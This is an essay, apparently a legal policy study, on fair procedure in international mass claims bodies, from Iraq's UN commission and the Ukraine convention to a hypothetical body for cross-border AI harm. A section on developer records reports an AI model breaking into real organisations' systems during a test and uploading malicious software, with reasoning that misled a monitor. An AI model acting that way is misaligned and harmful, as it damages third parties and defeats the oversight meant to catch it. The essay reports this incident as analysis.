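| Duty under the convention to pay awards | None | None | The sums awarded, or another amount agreed to by Ukraine |

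As long as Russia stays outside, the new commission does not have to send it any claim, tell it that a claim exists or consider its reply. Iraq was entitled to the periodic Article 16 reports and could comment on them before the panels decided. The nearest equivalent in the convention is the Council's twice-yearly report to the Assembly, which must cover the number of claims considered, the total awarded in each category and any significant factual or legal matters. Russia could hear these reports as an observer, but only after the awards were made.

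An observer can also make statements without admitting anything, which is useful to a government that rejects the scheme. But it would be speaking to an assembly of states, and the panels that will examine the claims have no duty to read what it submits. Iraq had a similar problem when it addressed the Governing Council in Geneva without having seen the files.

The convention leaves some room for a better procedure. Article 20 requires "appropriate procedural safeguards" in all proceedings, and the Council must adopt rules on evidence and on "procedures for resolving disputed issues". As soon as Russia expresses interest in joining, the Council must also write rules for Russia's participation. These could give Russia full access to large claims or almost none. The Assembly must approve them by consensus, so any member, including Ukraine, could block them.

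Russia would have real arguments to make, for example if a Ukrainian air-defence missile missed a Russian drone and fell on a block of flats in Kyiv. The convention has no equivalent of Decision 7, which made Iraq pay for damage caused by either side. A panel could still reasonably hold that the damage resulted from Russia's aggression, since nobody would have fired the missile without it. Thousands of claims may depend on this point, and the panels may have to settle it without hearing from Russia.

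### Who would decide and who could overrule them

Three commissioners would sit on each panel, as at the UN Compensation Commission. Member states may nominate candidates, but lawyers, accountants and other specialists can also apply directly. The Secretariat screens the candidates, the Assembly approves a list, and the Council appoints commissioners from it. Nobody may exclude a candidate solely because of nationality, so a Russian lawyer could in principle serve.

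Unlike the Governing Council, the Council cannot change the amount of an award itself. A panel's recommendation stands unless the Council sends it back, with reasons, on grounds set out in the rules. If it does, the panel reconsiders the claim. In exceptional cases the Council can refer the matter to a review panel of three chairs from other panels. If the Council still objects after that, the Assembly decides.

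These steps make a mistaken award more likely to be corrected than it was in Geneva, but only the Council can start them. Neither a claimant nor Russia has the right to ask for a review, and the final decision cannot be appealed.

Ukraine and Russia must abstain when the Council votes on panels, rules of evidence, methods of valuation and awards. This partly answers the complaint that interested governments sat in judgment on Iraq. But the convention does not require them to abstain in the Assembly, which approves the rules and the list of commissioners and makes the final decision in disputed cases. Ukraine will have one vote there, like every other member. The abstention rule also does not cover other countries whose companies have lost property in Ukraine. Those companies may be able to claim, and their governments could sit on the Council and vote.

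Neutral governments will also be hard to find on the Council. The convention could be signed only by members of the Council of Europe, states that took part in the conference on it, and states that voted for the 2022 resolution. Others need an invitation. The first nine Council members will come from the governments that ratified early, which are likely to be among Ukraine's firmest supporters. Russia may have no sympathisers on the Council, whereas Iraq had some on the UNCC's Governing Council.

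### How the convention could bind Russia

A treaty cannot bind a state that has not accepted it, so Russia has no duty to accept this body's calculation of what it owes. Russia still has a duty under general international law to repair the damage caused by its unlawful acts.

Russia can join at any time if it declares that it accepts responsibility for the damage caused by its wrongful acts. It must also agree to honour the awards and provide the money for them, "or some other amount agreed to by Ukraine", and to repay what the other members have spent on the new commission. Its withdrawal would take effect only after ten years, or when the convention ended, while any other member can leave after twelve months.

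Russia would therefore have to concede a great deal to be admitted. The Security Council demanded similar concessions from Iraq in 1991, but Iraq accepted them under threat of more war and still got no seat. If Russia ever made the declaration, it would probably do so as part of a peace settlement or after a change of government.

The phrase about another amount could matter more than anything in the chapters on procedure. It would allow Ukraine and Russia to replace the total of the awards with a negotiated sum, which is close to what Graefrath wanted for Iraq. Russia would then make its case in negotiations at the end instead of answering claims along the way. Ukraine's negotiators would know from the awards how much to ask for, and could use them to help divide the money. But many claimants might receive only part of what the panels had awarded them.

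If Russia never joins, the awards have no clear source of money. Members do not have to fund them, and claimants cannot enforce them in a member's courts unless that country's law expressly allows it. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum on Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* notes that the convention envisages a compensation fund but does not create one. The convention also gives the new commission no right to the roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank money that Western governments froze in 2022.

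### Signatures, ratifications and money

Thirty-four states and the European Union signed the convention on the first day, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2025). By 1 October 2026, forty states and the EU had signed. Ratification, by which a government formally commits itself, has been slower. Mykola Tochytskyi, Ukraine's representative to the Council of Europe, said that nine states and the EU had ratified, as ZMINA reported. The convention needs twenty-five ratifications. About ten more countries had told Ukraine they planned to ratify soon, which would still leave it about five short.

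The Netherlands ratified the convention in September. It chairs the committee preparing the new commission, whose planned seat is The Hague, according to h.ua's *Нідерланди ратифікували конвенцію про Міжнародну компенсаційну комісію для України* (2026). In October the German parliament passed a law approving the convention, according to Ukrinform's *Бундестаг схвалив участь Німеччини в Міжнародній компенсаційній комісії для України* (2026).

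German participation would help meet a second condition, that the ratifying states account for at least half of the Register's 2025 budget, or about €3.7 million. Large countries pay much more of that budget than small ones. Another three months must pass after both conditions are met, so even if the missing governments all ratified in December 2026, the convention could not enter into force before 1 April 2027.

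Members will pay for the new commission until Russia does. The biggest contributors have protected themselves against the cost by requiring that all of them agree before the Assembly can set up panels or take over the Register's work. If there is not enough money for the next twelve months and no other source can be found, the Assembly must close the new commission. The UN Compensation Commission did not have this problem after 1996, because Iraq's oil paid for it.

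Supporters describe the convention mainly as a promise to the victims. Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, said at the signing that the new commission represented "justice and hope" for tens of thousands of victims, according to commonspace.eu's *Council of Europe launches new International Claims Commission for Ukraine*. A supporter quoted by the Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, said it turned the inevitability of responsibility "from a principle into an operating mechanism". That is premature, because nobody has yet received any money through it. Tochytskyi was more candid in saying that trust would not grow until people saw a first real payment.

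Defenders of the convention can also say that Russia is responsible for its own absence, since it may join whenever it likes. This is a fair answer to the complaint that Russia has no vote, but a weaker one to the complaint that claims are decided without its evidence. International courts send documents to a state that refuses to appear and set a deadline for its reply. If it doesn't reply, they must still satisfy themselves that the claim is sound. The new commission could do the same with its largest claims, without requiring Russia to admit anything first. Russia might ignore most of the documents, but a later Russian government would find it harder to call the awards one-sided.

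### Lessons from Geneva and the price of consent

Eritrea and Ethiopia both had procedural rights because the arbitration needed both states' agreement. Neither would have let the other choose all the arbitrators or withhold its evidence. The mass claims process that the arbitrators offered drew more on the UN Compensation Commission, using the part of its work that even many critics accepted.

Kosovo is different because the UN mission did not need anyone's consent, so it could have proceeded without an appeal to a court. But the mission had made the European Convention on Human Rights part of the law in Kosovo, and the Convention entitles people to have a tribunal decide disputes over their property. This is a more likely reason for the appeal than anything critics had written about Iraq. It also fits the European sanctions cases, in which individuals gained protections that states could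 not claim.

The convention for Ukraine takes much of its design from the Commission, including three-member panels, a council of states and the lack of an appeal. Several of its changes match criticisms of the Commission. The Council must give reasons and cannot simply rewrite an amount. The two governments most concerned abstain on awards. Commissioners and staff cannot have a financial interest in any matter before them. The new commission must prevent double compensation, and its members must try to help by exchanging information, which addresses Graefrath's worry about paying twice.

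The convention's text does not mention Iraq, so the link is an inference. The drafters may have followed what had become standard for international bodies by 2025. But lawyers designing a claims commission with this structure must have studied the last one. The rule that the Council must send an award back instead of changing it also looks very much like a response to Fox's doubts about the commissioners' independence.

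Other provisions exist because the convention depends on consent. The open invitation to Russia, the possibility of a negotiated amount and the ten-year notice period would make little sense in a scheme the Security Council could impose. The large contributors' veto over the start of the panels reflects the need for consent from the governments that have to pay in the meantime.

The drafters did more to improve the selection and independence of the decision-makers than to secure a hearing for the respondent. Russia has no more of a guarantee of access to claim files than Iraq had, though this was the central complaint about the UN Compensation Commission. The drafters may have seen little point in offering rights to a government that would refuse them, and Ukraine is unlikely to have welcomed the idea. Some claimants also live under Russian occupation, and those claiming for torture could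 be in serious danger if Russia learned their names.

### Waiting for a reply and reading it

People who object that a hearing causes delay often fail to distinguish the time the respondent needs to prepare a reply from the time the panel needs to consider it.

The time spent waiting for the respondent's answers need not grow with the number of claims. If a body sends out 7,000 files on the same day with a six-month deadline, it waits six months for all of them. If it has other work to do in the meantime, it may lose no time at all. In Geneva, Iraq could have read the company and government files while the panels decided the small individual claims, if it had had the money and staff.

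The time panels spend considering replies does grow with the number of claims. Companies, governments and international organisations filed about 7,100 claims. If we assume an extra half day for each reply, although a reply on a simple claim might take an hour and one on a refinery a week, these claims would have added some 3,500 working days, or about nine months for nineteen panels working 250 days a year. Including the nearly 14,000 large individual claims would have raised the delay to a little over two years. The Commission took more than a decade to decide its claims, so a nine-month delay would have been tolerable and a two-year delay at least debatable.

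With millions of claims, hearing the respondent on each one would take too long. If two million Ukrainians filed and Russia's reply added one hour to each claim, twenty panels each working 2,000 hours a year would need fifty more years. Russia could instead comment once on the method for each of the 43 categories, such as how to value a destroyed flat in Kharkiv without a site visit. Even if a panel spent two weeks on each set of comments, twenty panels sharing the work would finish in a little over a month.

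A body can let the respondent test a random sample of files, with the names removed, and apply the resulting error rate to the rest of the category. This can catch mistakes that comments on a method cannot, such as a claim for a flat that never existed. The respondent would have to accept that some individual errors survive. If the sample turned up many false claims, claimants would have to accept a small reduction, which is unfair to the honest ones but less unfair than making them wait fifty years.

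A determined respondent can still cause delay by asking for extensions, filing thousands of pages or waiting until the last week to appoint a lawyer. But a panel can hold it to the deadlines, as the panel in the Kuwaiti oil-well case did with Iraq.

In the three later programmes, the respondent's right to answer was not the main obstacle to finishing. The arbitrators for Eritrea and Ethiopia issued their awards, though late. Kosovo's claims commission decided some 40,000 claims, with its decisions subject to court review. The body for Ukraine would give its respondent the least opportunity to answer of the three, yet at the end of 2026 it has not been able to start because too few governments have ratified the convention.

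## What AI developers and their host states could demand

No international body compensates people in one country for harm caused by an AI system built in another. According to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. The convention has no compensation fund and leaves remedies to each country's law. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the world's AI rules a patchwork, with limits on their scope, membership or enforcement. In 2022, the European Commission proposed common EU rules to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, but it withdrew them in February 2025 because the parties involved could not agree (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

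Governments that wanted a compensation body would have to write most of its procedure themselves. The most likely respondents would be the leading AI companies and the countries that host them, mainly the United States and China. All of them are in a much stronger position than Iraq was in 1991.

### Proposals about liability and money

Tran (2026), of the London School of Economics, deals directly with cross-border AI harm in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*. Tran looks for models in how nuclear accidents, vaccine injuries and financial crises are handled, but deliberately does not design an institution.

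The nuclear treaties are the most developed of these models. Under the Paris Convention, the company that operates a reactor is liable for an accident whether or not it was at fault. According to Tran, the money comes in three layers: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together. During the drafting, Germany and Austria objected that sending every claim to the operator would free other negligent people from liability.

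Whoever has to pay for AI harm would also have to defend the claim. Suppose a hospital installs a foreign model badly and patients die. If the developer alone is liable, it has to answer the claims, although the hospital has the patient records and knows how it set up the system. Tran discusses how hard it would be to choose the liable party, but not what evidence that party could see or what it could say in its defense.

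Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other leading developers should pay the rest, in shares set by a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and revenue. He takes the idea from the funds that American insurers maintain for customers of a bankrupt competitor.

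Friedman leaves the original finding of liability to ordinary law and does not discuss whether the other companies could contest it. They might have the best reason to, because once the damages exceed everything the liable company owns, its competitors would pay any further damages for a disaster they did not cause. Unless somebody gave them the files, they would also know as little about the claims as Iraq usually did.

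The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) as a model bill for American states. It would make developers liable without fault for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted on its own, and victims could go to court even if they had signed an arbitration clause. The bill has no special procedure for defendants, so a developer would have the usual rights to see evidence, question witnesses and appeal. A foreign company could also be liable, but a state court would struggle to collect from one whose assets were all in China.

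Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommended compulsory insurance and a cap on what developers could owe. Trout would remove most of their defences but still let them argue that the claimant wrongfully caused the damage or failed to limit it. Developers could hardly argue either without knowing what the claimant did, so the scheme would need to give them some access to the claims, though Trout does not say this.

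The AI Frontiers guest article *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests covering the largest losses with catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These investors might also want a hearing on whether the disaster met the definition.

Most of these writers say little about hearings, probably because they want to make developers more careful and find enough money for victims. National courts already have rules for hearing a defendant, but an international body has only the rules its founders write. Iraq's exclusion from the UN Compensation Commission shows that those rules can omit many of the protections a defendant would have in a national court.

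### What the United States and China could insist on

The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII, which the Council used against Iraq. Either government could therefore stop the Council from creating a body designed to make it pay. The General Assembly could recommend one, as it did for Ukraine, but it could not order anyone to take part.

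Host states have sometimes agreed to pay for damage abroad. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, harmed crops and forests across the border in Washington State. A private company owned the smelter, but the Canadian government agreed to pay $350,000 for the damage up to 1932 and let an arbitral tribunal decide on the rest. Canada and the United States each chose an arbitrator and argued its own case.

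The Space Liability Convention of 1972 is a better guide to what great powers will accept, since both the United States and China have joined it. A state must pay for damage on the ground from rockets and satellites launched from its territory, including private ones, regardless of fault. If the governments have not settled a claim after a year, either can ask for a commission with one member chosen by each side and a chair chosen jointly. The commission's decision is only a recommendation unless both governments have agreed to be bound by it.

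States have never used this commission. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada asked for about C$6 million. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981, after negotiations.

A treaty on AI would probably look more like this than like Resolution 687. Washington and Beijing could insist on helping to choose the panels, seeing the claims against them and having time to reply. They would have no reason to accept an Article 16 report in place of the claim files. They might also want the result to be only a recommendation.

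Host states might be more moderate about the standard of proof. A Chinese model could harm an American hospital, and an American model could harm a Chinese bank, so each government would be writing rules for its own victims as well as its own companies. Eritrea and Ethiopia, which brought claims against each other, had a similar reason for restraint. A country such as Bangladesh or Kenya, with many users but no leading developer, would mostly be a claimant. It would want simple forms and quick payments, and it would have less to offer in return.

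Tran expects the rivalry between the United States and China to obstruct any agreement, because neither trusts the other and both may prefer to leave foreigners with the costs. A government able to insist on a full hearing can also insist on a low cap on payments, an exemption for military systems, or no treaty at all. Victims' governments might sensibly give way on procedure to get more money, since granting a right to see the files would cost victims far less than accepting a cap.

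Countries seeking compensation could also leave out the host states and deal directly with the companies, which lack the immunity that governments generally have in each other's courts. The European Union, India and Brazil could create a claims body together, require developers to accept it before selling in their markets, and collect from a developer's local revenue if it refused to pay. The United States might retaliate with tariffs, but it could not veto the plan. The developers would then have to rely mainly on their own legal rights.

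### Companies in court

Under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, anyone whose civil rights and obligations are being decided is entitled to a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time, before an independent and impartial tribunal. Unlike a foreign state, a company can complain to the European Court of Human Rights that a government has violated this right.

In 1993 a Dutch company, Dombo Beheer, won such a case. It had disagreed with its bank about what their representatives had said at a meeting. The Dutch courts heard the bank's representative but refused to hear the company's, although only those two had attended. The European judges held that each side must be able to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage.

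Four years later the Court ruled for a French couple whose daughter had died after hospital treatment. A court-appointed expert had interviewed witnesses and studied documents without giving the parents a proper chance to comment, and his report was likely to decide the case. Iraq was in a similar position because it never saw the advice that consultants gave the environmental panel. A developer could probably challenge such secrecy in Europe.

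Article 6 does not require a separate hearing on every small claim. An administrative body can decide first, provided a court can thoroughly review its decision. A European claims body could therefore process two million claims by computer and leave the developer's serious objections to a judge.

Article 6 could still be an obstacle for a claims body outside Europe when it tried to collect money in Europe. In 1987 a church court in Rome annulled the marriage of an Italian woman named Pellegrini. It had summoned her without explaining the case and had not shown her the file. The Italian courts gave effect to the annulment, and in 2001 the European Court held that they should first have checked whether she had received a fair hearing. Italy had this duty because it had signed the Convention, even though the Vatican had not. By the same reasoning, a German court should check whether a foreign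 claims body had treated a developer fairly before letting it seize the developer's bank account in Frankfurt.

Outside Europe, a developer could invoke the New York Convention, under which more than 170 countries enforce foreign arbitral awards. Article V(1)(b) lets a court refuse enforcement if the losing party did not receive proper notice or was "otherwise unable to present his case". The exception is narrow. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains that the defect must be serious, that courts cannot review the merits, and that they may enforce an award even when an exception applies.

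In 1992, a federal appeals court in New York used the exception to refuse to enforce an award of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. Avco, an American manufacturer of aircraft engines, had asked the tribunal how to prove what its Iranian customers owed. A judge there approved its plan to submit audited summaries instead of thousands of invoices. He had left by the time the tribunal decided the case, and his successors rejected much of Avco's claim because it had not submitted the invoices. Avco ended up owing Iran about $3.5 million. The court held that the tribunal had misled Avco about the evidence it needed.

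Iran then complained to the tribunal about the American government, which had promised that its courts would enforce the awards. In 1998 the tribunal ordered the United States to compensate Iran. A host state that makes the same promise about AI awards might have to pay if its own courts refuse to enforce one against a developer. It would have a financial reason, as well as a political one, to want a fair procedure from the start.

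The New York Convention covers arbitration, which normally depends on an agreement between the parties. A developer that had not agreed to arbitrate could argue that the claims body's decisions were not arbitral awards. Governments could require developers to sign an arbitration agreement before selling in their countries, which would make awards easier to enforce abroad. But a developer could then also invoke the Convention's exception to enforcement for parties that could not present their case.

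### Chevron's resistance to the Ecuador judgment

Texaco, which Chevron bought in 2001, produced oil in the Ecuadorian Amazon for about two decades and left behind hundreds of waste pits. Residents sued Texaco in New York in 1993. At the company's request, the American courts sent the dispute to Ecuador, where the residents sued Chevron in 2003. In 2011 a court in Lago Agrio ordered Chevron to pay about $18 billion, roughly half of it as a penalty for not apologising. Ecuador's National Court of Justice later reduced this to $9.5 billion.

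Chevron had almost nothing left in Ecuador to seize. The residents tried and failed to collect in Canada, Brazil and Argentina. The Canadian courts refused to let them take the assets of a Canadian subsidiary to pay the parent company's debt.

Chevron also sued the residents' American lawyer, Steven Donziger, in New York. In 2014 a federal judge found that Donziger's team had secretly arranged for its own consultants to write a supposedly neutral expert's report, had promised the Ecuadorian judge a bribe, and had written the judgment for him. Donziger denied the bribery, and the main witness to it was a former Ecuadorian judge whom Chevron was paying. But an appeals court upheld the ruling, and in 2018 an arbitral tribunal in The Hague also found that the judgment was the product of fraud.

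Chevron took part in the Lago Agrio case for almost eight years, with far more lawyers than the residents had, so its best argument against the judgment was corruption rather than exclusion. If a claims body wants foreign courts to enforce its awards, it should therefore give respondents a right of reply and also be able to show who wrote its experts' reports and what the reports relied on.

The case also supports the view that companies already have too many ways to resist claims. The American judge did not decide whether Chevron was responsible for the pollution. More than thirty years after the first lawsuit, the residents have not collected the judgment. Chevron could afford to fight in several countries at once, and a leading AI developer could do the same.

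### A levy without blame

A fund can avoid some of these disputes by paying victims without finding anyone at fault. In the American programme for vaccine injuries, manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. Injured people claim against the government, and the manufacturer is not a party. It usually has little reason to seek a role, since an individual award does not raise its tax or establish that it did anything wrong.

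Tran describes similar schemes for COVID-19 vaccines, which covered people in countries with weak courts and even in war zones. But Tran warns that if governments paid for an AI fund, companies would keep the profits while taxpayers covered the losses. A levy on developers would largely avoid this problem.

If developers with combined annual revenue of $500 billion paid 0.2 per cent into a fund, it would raise $1 billion a year. A company with a tenth of the revenue would pay $100 million, whichever model had caused the harm. Even if the fund passed on all its costs to developers, a mistaken payment of $1,500 would cost that company $150, so a separate hearing would not be worth the money. The company should still be able to comment on the rate and the payment rules, and to challenge its own bill, for example by arguing that the fund had counted revenue from ordinary software.

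The case for less process weakens once the fund starts to assign blame. If it raises one company's levy after an accident, recovers money from a developer it considers reckless, or announces that a particular model caused deaths, the company concerned has much more to lose and should see the evidence. Friedman's formula is an intermediate case because each company's share would depend on how risky it was, so a company could reasonably ask to see the calculation.

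A flat levy also gives developers less reason to be careful, because a careful developer pays as much as a careless one of the same size. A government that wants to encourage caution may therefore accept the cost of determining who was at fault, at least in the largest cases.

### Records that only the developer has

When the Commission excluded Iraq, the main risk was that Iraq would pay too much. Excluding an AI developer could also hurt the claimants, because the developer may have the only complete record of what its system did. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a second model bill, describes developers' access to design choices, training data and test results as "functionally exclusive". Future of Life Institute's summary of its strict liability bill (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is controlled by a few companies.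 Removing the need to prove negligence would help them, but someone would still have to establish which system caused the damage and whom it harmed.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The company had been testing whether the models could break into computers, and a configuration mistake had left a supposedly closed exercise connected to the internet. It found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not detected anything, so without the company's records they might never have known that they had a claim.

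Anthropic's first account was incomplete. While collecting material in August for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, the company found transcripts its search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

In September Anthropic also corrected its July explanation that the models attacked real targets because they took them for part of the exercise. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public library. The company reran the model from points in the transcript, changing the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards carrying on and that its behaviour had been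 reckless.

A claims panel would have needed access to the model to do this experiment. Reading the model's reasoning would not have been enough. That reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated, and when it was included, one of Anthropic's own monitoring systems flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the system flagged about half of the actions.

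METR had published a proposal for outside investigations of such incidents on 28 July. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access for an initial eight weeks.

Anthropic disclosed all this voluntarily, even though the correction made its models look worse. But it was not facing billions of dollars in claims. A developer facing such claims might search less eagerly or stop at the first explanation that suited it. A panel should therefore be able to demand the developer's records and test its account of them, as well as hear that account.

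Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has shown a plausible case. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. A claims body could treat missing logs in the same way.

### When the developer wants secrecy

Iraq wanted the files disclosed, but an AI developer could have good reasons to keep some confidential. A detailed record of a cyberattack might help someone repeat it, and training methods are valuable to competitors. In July Anthropic said it would release a lightly redacted transcript of the software upload, but it withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations affected. A host state might also argue for secrecy because its armed forces used the same model.

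If a panel relied on a developer's confidential evidence without showing it to the claimants, they would be in roughly Iraq's position before the UN Compensation Commission. A better arrangement would let a few of the claimants' lawyers and engineers study the material on the developer's premises, with penalties for leaking it, and give everyone else a summary. In the Kadi case, European judges accepted summaries as long as a court could see the originals. A developer that refused this arrangement should not be allowed to use the material to reduce an award.

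### Two million small claims and fifty large ones

Suppose an American company's AI agent runs payment systems for banks in thirty countries. After a faulty update, it spends a weekend sending money to the wrong accounts and deleting records. Two million people claim an average of $1,500 each for missing money, bank charges and late rent, or $3 billion in total. Fifty banks, hospitals and governments claim another $9 billion, an average of $180 million each.

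In this example, a treaty has already made the developer liable without fault, so the claims body only has to decide who lost money because of the failure and how much they lost. The body has ten panels, each working 250 eight-hour days a year, and its staff can process the small claims in bulk in about two years. The table compares three ways of treating the developer. The working times are assumptions.

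| | 1992 rules | Graded participation | Full adversarial hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims: developer's part | Comments on periodic summaries | Comments on the method and checks 2,000 sample files | Sees every file and has an hour's hearing on each |
| Small claims: time | 2 years | 2 years | 100 years |
| Large claims: developer's part | Comments on periodic summaries | Gets each file, six months to reply and a short hearing | Exchanges evidence for a year, then questions witnesses at a long hearing |
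| Large claims: panel's work on each | 30 days | 50 days | 100 days |
| Large claims: total time | 7 months | 18 months | 3 years |

Under the 1992 rules, which look fastest, the developer would not see the claims, so it would have little reason to volunteer its logs. Those logs may be the best evidence of which payments went wrong, because the agent has deleted many of the banks' records. The Commission could check departure claims against independent travel records, but here the developer holds the equivalent records. The developer could also ask courts in Europe and elsewhere not to enforce awards on large claims it had never seen. Even if the panels finished in seven months, claimants might spend the next ten years trying to collect.

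Under graded participation, the body would copy the logs on the first day so that nobody could alter them later. Staff would check the small claims against the logs and pay the clear cases. The developer could comment on the matching rules while claims were still arriving, and check a random sample of files with the names removed. If it disputed all 2,000 files in the sample and a panel spent half an hour on each, the panel would need about six months.

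Suppose the panel found that 120 of the 2,000 claims, or 6 per cent, were unfounded. The true rate for all two million would probably be between 5 and 7 per cent. At 6 per cent, the developer would be overpaying by $180 million. The body could cut every payment by 6 per cent, but the sample might show where the errors were. If most came from people whose banks had already refunded them, staff could check the refund records instead of cutting honest claimants' payments.

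For the large claims, the developer would get the files and have six months to reply. If the replies and short hearings cost an extra $2 million per claim, or $100 million in all, a 1.1 per cent reduction in the awards would cover the expense. The Mathews balancing test would easily justify this procedure. The large claims would also be finished before the small ones, so the developer's participation need not delay anyone's compensation compared with Geneva, where refugees had priority.

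Full hearings are possible only for the large claims, and if they cost an extra $10 million each, they would have to reduce the awards by 5.6 per cent to cover that cost. It would make more sense to reserve them for the few claims in which the two sides disagree about facts that documents cannot settle, such as whether a bank's engineers ignored a warning.

If the developer could not pay the full $12 billion and other companies had to cover the rest under Friedman's scheme, those companies should also be heard. They could appoint one lawyer to see the files and respond for all of them, so that they do not each repeat the same work on all fifty claims. Each company could still dispute its own share separately.

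### Delay and expensive lawyers

The best argument for giving developers fewer procedural rights is that they can profit from delay. If this developer could earn 5 per cent a year on the $9 billion that the large claimants want, each year's delay would be worth $450 million. Iraq could not profit in this way because the UN controlled its oil revenue.

Even with equal rights, the two sides would still have unequal resources. The developer could hire the best experts on its own system, while a public hospital in Dhaka might have one lawyer working on its claim. At the UN Compensation Commission, the Compensation Fund eventually paid for Iraq's experts. A body for AI harm might have to spend more on the claimants' experts than on the developer's.

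But a body can reduce the advantage of delay without withholding the files. It can charge realistic interest, make the developer deposit money at the start, and go ahead if the developer misses a deadline. It can also pay undisputed amounts at once. If the developer accepts $100 million of a hospital group's $180 million claim, the group can receive that $100 million before the body rules on the other $80 million.

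### When losers accept a decision

Respondents may also pay more willingly if they think the procedure was fair. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran experiments in which students played rival companies and faced accusations of spying on each other. Students who had a representative to argue for them in an adversarial procedure rated their procedure as fairer than did students whose cases were handled by an investigator, even when they lost.

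In 1990, the psychologist Allan Lind and two colleagues tested whether having a say makes a procedure seem fairer only because people hope to influence the result. Some students could comment on a work target before the experimenters set it, others only afterwards, and a third group not at all. The students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change anything still thought it fairer than those who had no say.

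A 1993 study by Lind and other colleagues is more relevant to developers, because it included companies in real lawsuits. American federal courts had sent these cases to arbitrators, whose awards either side could reject in favour of a trial. Both individuals and companies were more likely to accept an award if they thought the procedure had been fair.

An invitation to comment is not always enough. Other experiments have found that asking people for their views can make them more resentful if they keep getting bad results. Iraq's experience with the Article 16 reports was much like this.

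A company may still refuse an award it considers fair if its lawyers think resisting could save it several billion dollars. The litigants in the 1993 study were deciding whether to go on to trial, usually over far smaller sums. Governments may be even harder to persuade, as the case of Eritrea and Ethiopia suggests. Perceived fairness is therefore a useful extra reason to hear a developer, but the developer's logs and the courts' power to refuse enforcement are stronger reasons.
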